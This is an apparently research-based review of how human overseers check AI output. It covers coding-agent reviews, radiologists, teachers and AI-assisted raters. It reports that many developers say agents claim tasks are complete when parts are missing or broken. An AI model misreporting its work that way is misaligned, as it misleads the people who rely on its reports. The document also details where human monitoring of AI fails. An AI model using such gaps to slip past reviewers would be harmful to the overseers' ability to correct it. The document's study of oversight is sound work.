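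A visible failure might prompt people to start checking again. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks and had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

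Participants fixed silent defects in 12 of 24 cases when the defect came straight after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to reassure people, but those 11 cases came from only six participants. It also isn't clear that an obvious failure made participants more alert, since they fixed silent defects about as often before they had met one (39%) as after (40%).

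### When errors are rare

People who keep checking can still miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a security officer looks through luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything seem to stop searching each image sooner.

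Some of these misses were slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when searchers could take back their last answer, which suggests that people were pressing "no" out of habit and noticed the tool a moment too late. But when someone supervises an agent, a command may finish running before she can take back her approval.

In the formula, d therefore depends partly on p. As a system improves, reviewers are less likely to encounter an error in each check and less likely to catch one when they do. A better system can still leave fewer errors behind. In a thousand of Wolfe's images, searchers would miss 35 tools if 500 were present and 3 if only 10 were. But anyone who tests reviewers in a trial full of errors will overestimate the share they catch when a system seldom makes one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, four of the six tasks began with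 faulty code, so people who use a more reliable agent at work may well catch a smaller share of its silent defects.

### Work that looks finished

Readers treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people were slightly more likely to judge the easy ones true. Fluency may be some guide to a human writer's accuracy, because someone who writes unclearly may also have the facts wrong. But language models write fluently whether or not they are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

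In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did with such code. They recorded how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result:

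| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 in all, or 39%.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Only a test with a refund or a careful reading of the code would expose the fault. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although that check was relevant. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work.

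Hardly anyone stopped checking altogether. Most of the participants who failed had made some effort but misdirected it. They seldom suspected this, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second half of the session, after seeing their earlier results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, compared with 28% in the first half. They made extra checks equally often in both halves, but in the second half they directed them better and interpreted the results better. Skill probably mattered too. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

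Checking is also less worthwhile when it is poorly aimed. If d is 0.39 instead of 0.6, the developer in the earlier example should check only if more than about 3% of changes are faulty.

### More changes than reviewers can read

For a reviewer with a long queue, c includes more than the value of her time. If she receives twenty-four changes and has time to read twelve, reading one means she can't read another. She should read the twelve where a check is worth most, and some of those she skips may be well above the 2% threshold.

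*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had reached only 1.5 times its earlier level.

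| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did more after the change, although these percentages make it look as if they did less. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, the number approved without comment from about 50 to 155, and the number with no human review from 11 to about 99. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews each month as before, roughly three, while approving twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have run out of time than to have lost interest.

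Reviewers also don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

It is unclear whether the company should have reviewed more. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more common than new features in the days after an AI-written change. If few changes were faulty, the company may have been right to let many pass. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects.

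Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

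Still, 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

### What usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records of Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

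Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but the same figures could arise without much watching. A user who approves each command can object by saying no. Once she turns approvals off, she can object only by interrupting, so interruptions may rise even if she objects less often overall. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and others came from people who already had all the help they needed. The experienced group also excludes people who didn't like the tool enough to reach 750 sessions.

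In its August article, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, and infers that they look at plans more closely. They may, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, whereas she will seldom have a preference about a command that lists files.

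Surveys measure attention a little more directly, since people can say whether they looked. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Code review and action approval are thus somewhat separate habits, and a developer who reads code carefully can still approve an action such as deleting a database without checking it closely.

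The 61% includes anyone who approves web searches without close review but studies every deletion, so it may not indicate neglect. Developers were most likely to skip close review for internet and tool access (36%) and least likely for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%), roughly as they would if they were sampling sensibly. Other results fit that explanation less well. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where L is highest, reported approving more often without close review for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were also more likely to skip close review of some action (70%, compared with 43%). Heavy use could explain part of this, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

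Even a person who reads the request may learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agent incidents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the request was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. When d is that low, a user who approves requests unread does almost as well as one who reads them carefully.

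*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that learns what to allow from past approvals could then treat a tired user's clicks as her considered wishes.

### Signs that checking has stopped

A person who is reading carefully may leave no trace in a log. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 43% on tasks where they didn't, so treating typing as a sign of diligence would have given the wrong result. But a user who types nothing for ten minutes may also be disengaged, like the interviewee who scrolled through YouTube while his agent worked.

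| Sign | How reliable it is |
|---|---|
| The person approves nearly everything | Poor. A careful person also approves nearly everything when the system is nearly always right. |
| The person approves without comment | Poor for a single review, since there may be nothing to say. A rising share across a team suggests that review is getting thinner. |
| The person has turned on automatic approval | Good evidence that nobody checks each action beforehand, but no evidence about later checks. |
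| The person spends less time than usual | Fairly good. Participants spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 where they recognised it, though some of the extra time probably went on repairs. |
| The person seldom pauses while typing | Promising, but the evidence comes from one small experiment. |
| The person says she is unsure, or confident | Poor. Confidence was almost as high after missed defects as after fixed ones. |
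| The person says she checked less thoroughly than usual | Moderate. Ratings fell when people checked less than they normally did, but they can't show which of two people is more careful. |
| Eye movements and heart rate | Poor. Neither reliably separated successful checks from failed ones. |
| No check could have exposed the likely error | The best sign of ineffective checking, but someone has to know what the likely errors are. |

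Time and self-rated thoroughness are useful mainly when compared with the same person's habits. The fast radiologist in the eye-tracking experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues was also fast without the AI, so a fixed minimum reading time would have flagged that reader on every film. The 16 programmers who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task they got right.

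To use the last sign in the table, a supervisor has to look at what the person tested. If the code handles refunds and nobody tested a refund, the check was inadequate even if it took an hour. A supervisor can therefore use this sign before anything has gone wrong, whereas a missed error can reveal an inadequate check only when the code contains an error.

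## How professionals engage with AI or avoid doing so

Software records and questionnaires give only indirect evidence of whether professionals examine an AI's advice. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists at work. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital with 40 radiologists from three departments that used AI tools, and took notes on more than 1,000 cases.

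### Three departments and three tools

In each department, radiologists read the images and formed a view before they looked at the AI's result. None of the tools gave reasons.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | CT scan, in thin slices | Mammograms from two angles | One X-ray of the hand |
| **What the tool showed** | A circle around each suspected nodule (a small lump) | A shape on each area it classed as malignant | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
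| **How often it disagreed with the radiologist** | In most cases | In the large majority of cases | In roughly two-thirds of cases |
| **Usual disagreement** | It marked extra areas | It marked extra areas | It gave a higher or lower age |
| **What the radiologist did** | Examined the marked area and regularly changed her view | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept her answer |

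The bone-age tool's results may have differed less from the radiologists' than these figures suggest. Radiologists compare the X-ray with a textbook that has one picture for each year of age, so they report whole years, while the tool could report 6 years and 4 months. When doctors use the result to help decide whether a child needs growth hormone, they mainly need to know if the bone age is normal. In published tests, the tool's results had matched radiologists' on whether the bone age was normal in over 95% of cases.

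Lebovitz and colleagues call the breast and bone-age departments "unengaged", and write that such professionals either ignore an AI's results or accept them blindly. However, they describe no department that accepted results with little reflection. The breast radiologists ignored the results. The bone-age radiologists rarely used them but did not always dismiss them at once. One had put a child's bone age between 8 and 9 when the tool gave an age close to 10. She tried to work out why the two differed, rechecked the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her answer. Only the lung radiologists regularly accepted results, and they examined them first.

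Lebovitz and colleagues use "unengaged" for radiologists who did not relate the AI's result to their own reasoning. These radiologists could still make an effort. The one with the bone-age X-ray tried to relate the two and failed, and the breast radiologists had studied each mammogram carefully before they opened the AI's advice. Lebovitz and colleagues also argue that unengaged use is close to automation. This would be true of a radiologist who copies every result, but one who ignores every result is practically working without AI.

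### How the lung radiologists examined a result

The lung radiologists had a routine for disagreements, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". The name is slightly misleading because the tool could not answer questions. What the radiologists questioned was the scan, at the place the tool had marked. A typical case went like this:

1. The radiologist searched the scan herself, first in slices of five millimetres and then in slices of one millimetre, and decided which spots were nodules.
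2. She clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the tool's first mark.
3. She zoomed in on the mark and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while a nodule ends abruptly.
4. She changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
5. She opened earlier scans, if there were any, to see whether the spot had changed.
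6. She rejected the mark, accepted it, or combined it with her own view.

One radiologist was puzzled by three marks the tool had placed on spots he had not reported. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly recognised two marks as normal parts of the bones around the chest. He changed nothing, but he now had a reason from this patient's scan for overruling the tool.

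This routine took extra time, even on simple cases, though Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how much. The lung radiologists were also overworked, but they thought the tool helped them find nodules they would otherwise miss. One called it "worth the extra time in my mind". When the tool's results failed to load, another radiologist messaged a technician, then phoned, and read a different case while she waited.

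The breast radiologists had less time to spare. Each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day, averaging less than three minutes per patient. If the tool put extra marks on 80 of those patients' mammograms, and checking the marks properly took one minute per mammogram, the checks would add 80 minutes to the day.

### Why unexplained disagreement is hard to use

Radiologists in all three departments became less certain when the tool disagreed with them, which is partly how advice should work. But if a colleague marks a nodule on a lung that a radiologist thought was clear, she can ask what he saw. He might point to an edge that looks irregular, which she can then check. The tool gave the radiologists only a circle, so they knew that either the tool or their own reading was probably wrong but couldn't tell which.

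A radiologist who doubts her judgment after an AI tool disagrees with it could examine the scan again, as the lung radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues did. She could also dismiss the doubt in a few seconds by deciding that the tool marks everything, which restores her confidence but teaches her nothing about the patient. Dismissing the doubt in this way resembles Lazarus and Folkman's emotion-focused coping. Lebovitz and colleagues recorded much frustration with unexplained results, but they did not measure stress or relief, so coping is only one possible interpretation of what they saw.

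The breast radiologists may instead have correctly learned that the marks meant little. They had reviewed their tool's results for years and said it kept marking scars and harmless specks of calcium. Frequent false marks make each mark less informative. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance that a spot is malignant, and the tool marks 90% of malignant spots. A mark raises the chance to about 51% if the tool also marks 4.5% of harmless spots, but only to about 10% if it marks 45% of them.

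Nobody knows whether the radiologists were right to ignore the tool, because the researchers could not follow the patients' health over time. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the area benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but one case without a long-term outcome is weak evidence.

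Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed for three reasons: how far the tool reduced uncertainty, how much time radiologists had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, which a circle on the scan helps them avoid. The breast radiologists found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark didn't help them do so. The bone-age radiologists had a single X-ray, which they had already studied. These explanations are plausible, but the study cannot show which mattered most because it covered only three departments, which differed in all these ways at once.

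### Later tools in Germany and Kenya

The hospital's tools date from 2019 or earlier, and later evidence shows that breast radiologists don't always dismiss an AI's marks. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologists first read each mammogram without an alert. If they judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

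The AI group included 260,739 women, and alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations, or fewer than one in a hundred. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 women being called back and 204 breast cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven alerts shown. Some of the rejected alerts may also have marked cancers. Radiologists who see alerts this rarely, and only when they are about to call a mammogram normal, have a much better reason to look again than the breast radiologists in the US hospital had.

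Reading times suggest that many radiologists did look. The median was 99 seconds for examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. But suspicious mammograms probably take longer to read anyway, and the recorded time includes the reading before any alert. Radiologists could also accept an alert without careful thought. In German screening, a mammogram that one reader finds suspicious goes to a conference of several radiologists, so an unsure reader could leave the decision to the conference.

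The same software also labelled more than half of the examinations as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each of these, perhaps because they trusted the label too much or because the images were easy. Despite the label, they sent about 5% of these examinations in the AI group to a conference, and 20 of the women whose examinations they sent had cancer.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, after adjustment for differences between the groups. But they chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so those who disliked it could avoid it. Vara, which makes the software, also took part in the study.

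*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used a tool based on a language model that checks their notes for mistakes. In the early version, clinicians had to request feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. When Penda reviewed a sample of cases, it found many in which the feedback was correct and useful but the clinician had not acted on it.

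In the next version, the model ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to open red warnings before continuing. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with this version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. This suggests that people who disregard correct advice can stop doing so.

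The figures warrant some caution. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model the tool used, carried out the study. Independent doctors judged the errors from the written records, so better notes may account for part of the improvement. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that first produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but some clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger a warning.

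In Penda's early tests, the model at first ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was uncomfortable to take it back. A clinician in that position might keep to the plan to avoid embarrassment, even if she could see that the advice was good. This comes close to egocentric coping, though Penda did not measure how often it happened.

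### What doctors say they do

Surveys and interviews mostly agree with what Lebovitz and colleagues saw, but what doctors say may differ from what they do. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who used a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. 22 of 65 said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten said it shortened their reading time.

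*Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) asked 17 radiologists how to settle a disagreement between a radiologist and an AI. Nine would prioritise human judgement and eight would have radiologists discuss the case. Some complained that AI cannot compare a mammogram with earlier ones and that it marks changes left by surgery or radiotherapy. A radiologist who knows about the treatment can rightly dismiss such a mark in seconds.

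The systematic review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025) found 18 studies in which most doctors and trainees (64% to 86%) said that doctors who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. These two answers should be counted separately, because a doctor who consults a colleague is looking for more evidence, while one who simply follows her own judgement may not be.

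The Thai radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong describe the most engagement with AI. They had used AI for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. One said they had learned what the AI often gets wrong and that they "check those again". If they work as they describe, radiologists can examine an AI's results even on X-rays, which lack the many slices of a CT scan, at least when they have time and know the tool's weaknesses.

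### Teachers and an unfair mark

When doctors see an AI's result, they usually know that they will have to answer for the diagnosis. One of the lung radiologists told Lebovitz and colleagues that she didn't know any radiologist who looked less closely because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". An experiment with teachers raises doubts about how reliably professionals correct an AI's mistakes.

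Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work in their subject. The teachers saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that the work had supposedly already received. The researchers randomly attributed this mark to either a colleague or an AI. They also randomly varied whether the student had four right answers, for a fair mark of 8, or only one, for a fair mark of 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

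| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average distance from the fair mark. Without these adjustments, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

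Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), the university's own article about the research, describes the teachers as less likely to correct the AI. However, the main result measures how far their marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers made a correction. More of them may have left the AI's 5 unchanged, or they may have raised it by less. If nobody gave a mark below 5 or above 8, teachers removed about 54% of the error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought the AI had, so much of it remained in both cases.

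The AI label had no clear effect when the mark was too lenient, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. In a joint analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. Teachers were further from the fair mark in the lenient version regardless of the label, perhaps because many dislike giving a 2.

The effect of the label did not vary significantly with how long teachers had taught, which was 20 years on average. It was significant among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those who taught humanities and those who felt confident with technology, but not among the counterparts of each group. Monash Business School says this shows that the people one would expect to be the best critics of AI defer to it most. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because some of the differences between groups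 are too uncertain to establish this.

The task also differed from ordinary marking. Teachers could work out the fair mark from the list, the mark affected no real student, and the survey took about seven minutes. Teachers might take more care over a real pupil's work, or less if they had many essays to mark in a short time. The researchers measured reliance but not engagement, because they did not record how closely anyone examined the work.

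As a group, teachers did less to correct an unfairly low mark from an AI than one from a colleague. This did not match their opinions of AI. When asked afterwards whether they would let an AI grade, they were slightly unwilling on average (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5), and many of those who added comments worried that an AI would overlook a student's illness or family troubles.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

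Professionals who expect blame for mistakes may follow an AI for protection, or they may override it because their own name is on the decision. Which of these is safer depends on how other people treat the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with a program and wants only to keep the blame she can expect as low as possible. Following the program is safer for her when:

q > F ÷ (F + O)

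Here q is the probability that the program is right, F is the blame she would get for following it when it is wrong, and O is the blame for overriding it when it is right.

If both mistakes bring equal blame, she should follow the program when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose her hospital reviews every alert that radiologists override, and a wrongly dismissed alert brings three times as much blame as a wrongly accepted one. The threshold falls to 25%, so she would accept some alerts she thinks are probably wrong. In another hospital, managers may insist that whoever signs the report should have known better than the program. If following a wrong program there brings three times as much blame as overriding a correct one, the threshold rises to 75%, and she would override some advice she thinks is probably right.

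In both hospitals, a radiologist could decide from the threshold and a rough idea of the program's accuracy, without looking at the film again. But responsibility can also make people look more closely, as the lung radiologist's remark suggests. A second look is worth more to her if it lowers the chance of a mistake she would have to answer for.

Fear of blame explains only some of the breast radiologists' behaviour. One of them said that if she found an area concerning, she couldn't skip a biopsy just because the tool considered it normal, as one would expect from someone who will have to answer for a missed cancer. But the same fear should have made her colleagues follow up the tool's extra marks, since it would look bad to miss a cancer that the tool had marked. Frequent false alarms and lack of time are better explanations for why they usually dismissed those marks.

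The teacher experiment can't test the effect of blame because nobody had to defend a mark. A teacher at a real school might find a harsh mark easier to defend to parents if an AI had suggested it, or harder if the parents thought she should have read the work herself.

### Is it moral disengagement?

Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people excuse themselves from their own moral standards. One way is to place responsibility on someone else, as when an official says he only followed orders. A teacher might similarly leave an unfair mark in place because she thinks of it as the AI's doing. This differs from disengagement in the sense of not examining the case, since she could study the work carefully, see that it deserves an 8, and still let the AI's 5 stand.

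Goulas and colleagues offer some evidence that might support this. After grading, teachers rated the colleague or AI that had given the first mark on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. The researchers estimated that the ability ratings could account for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and the responsibility ratings for 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and the ratings overlap.

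This is weak evidence of moral disengagement. Teachers rated the responsibility of whoever had given the first mark, so the rating does not show whether they felt less responsible themselves. They also gave the rating after grading, so some may have used it to justify how they had graded. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive for a similar reason.

The results for ability are also hard to reconcile. Goulas and colleagues say teachers left the AI's harsh mark unchanged because they considered the AI more able. Yet they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, for both harsh and lenient marks.

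Questionnaires would not establish whether AI makes people feel less responsible either. Even if people who score high on a scale of moral disengagement use AI more, AI may not be the cause. People's predictions about how guilty they would feel in an imagined case are not much better evidence, since they haven't had to make the decision.

A better experiment would ask teachers both what mark they think the work deserves and what mark they would enter. It would also tell some teachers that they must defend the entered mark to the student, and others that the AI's supplier will answer for it. If teachers who believe the work deserves an 8 enter a 5 more often when the supplier is answerable, they are excusing themselves. If teachers instead think the work deserves only a 6, the AI has changed their judgement, and they may feel fully responsible for a mark that is still unfair.

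## What disengagement does to human oversight

Organisations often justify using AI for serious decisions by having a person oversee it. For example, a benefits office might let a program recommend which payments to stop, provided a caseworker signs every decision. This protects claimants only if the caseworker catches the program's mistakes.

### What an overseer has to do

Suppose the program recommends stopping a family's benefit because it has counted one wage twice. To prevent this, the caseworker has to:

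1. notice that the wage appears twice
2. judge that this is an error and not a second job
3. have the authority to overrule the program and enough time to do so
4. overrule it

The family loses its money if any of these steps fails. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, the caseworker corrects only 41% of such errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Different forms of disengagement break different steps:

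| What the caseworker does | Step that fails | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the recommendation unread | Noticing | She never sees the second entry. |
| Ignores the program and decides from a glance at the file | Noticing | She may pay this family anyway, but she doesn't learn that the program counts wages twice, so nobody fixes it. |
| Holds to a view she has already formed | Judging | She already suspected fraud, so she takes the second entry for a hidden job. |
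| Leaves the decision to the program | Acting | She thinks the entry is probably a mistake but lets the recommendation stand, so that the decision won't be hers. |
| Puts the case off | Acting | The payment stops on the due date. |

The effect of disengagement on oversight depends heavily on what happens by default. If a program recommends stopping payments but each stop needs a caseworker's signature, a caseworker who ignores the program at least doesn't pass on its errors. If payments stop unless someone objects, ignoring the program has the same effect as accepting everything it recommends.

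The third step depends mostly on the employer, but it affects engagement too. A caseworker whose manager reverses all her overrides has little reason to look for errors. A warning can also come too late to act on. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. An operator who was watching the road might have noticed the danger sooner, but the car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes.

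People can also fail at the later steps even when the error is easy to see. The Greek teachers who left much of an unfair mark in place had a list of the student's right answers in front of them.

### When AI helps people check AI

One way to help overseers notice and judge errors is to give them an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied whether this works. They started from the idea that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so that each could correct some of the other's. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets:

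| Dataset | Questions | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which statements about a culture are true |
| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies is better |
| SafeAgentBench | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI's message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | The answers to reasoning puzzles |
| FACTS | 300 | The answers to factual search questions |
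| Diff-Aware | 120 | When the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent's behaviour is suspicious |

The researchers recruited 416 people online, who gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's. In the first condition, people worked alone. In the second, they saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence in it. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

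Both models also answered every question alone, and an "AI error" in this study is a wrong answer they gave that way. On Liar's Bench, for example, an AI error is the model's wrong verdict on whether a message is a lie. People "corrected" an error if they were right on a question that the model, working alone, got wrong. The model produced the advice people saw separately, so it could differ from the model's own answer, especially on FACTS and CulturalBench, where the models could search the web only when they answered alone.

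| Condition | Compared with | Right overall | Right where the AI was wrong | Right where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Sonnet (65.3% right) | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| No help | Gemini (63.4% right) | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

With Sonnet's possible answers, people corrected 20.6% of its errors instead of 36.7%, and their overall accuracy fell slightly. With Gemini's smaller questions, people corrected 21.8% of its errors instead of 36.2%, although their overall accuracy rose by two percentage points. In both cases, they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, so their mistakes became more like the model's.

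On SafeAgentBench, disengagement made people worse at rejecting unsafe plans. They correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help, and 84.9% with Gemini's. However, help from either model made them more accurate on safe plans.

People often got the right answer from Sonnet rather than by choosing it themselves. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Both datasets offer two answers, so choosing at random would have been right about half the time. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its written reasons may have persuaded them. Some of these questions may also have been misleading on their own.

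It's tempting to conclude that the assisted raters had stopped thinking, but Shi and colleagues give an example from Attune that suggests otherwise. Three people working alone took between 27 and 80 seconds and all chose the reply that the original user had preferred. Three people with Gemini's smaller questions took between 57 and 347 seconds and all chose the other one. Gemini had filled in its own answers, most of which pointed to the reply it favoured. A person can examine each step carefully and still end up at the AI's conclusion if the AI has chosen the steps. (Attune's labels are less reliable than most, because raters did not see the earlier conversation.)

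The study doesn't establish that the help caused these changes. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. They also paired each kind of help with only one model, so it's unclear whether the method or the model mattered more. The raters were online workers, and specialists might resist wrong advice better.

### How a steady average hides the change

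Suppose a company's AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers answer the same questions, first alone and then with AI help. Assume that they correct errors about as often as people did with and without Sonnet's help:

| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 200 questions the AI got wrong | 74 | 42 |
| Right on the 800 questions the AI got right | 600 | 632 |
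| Right in total | 674 | 674 |

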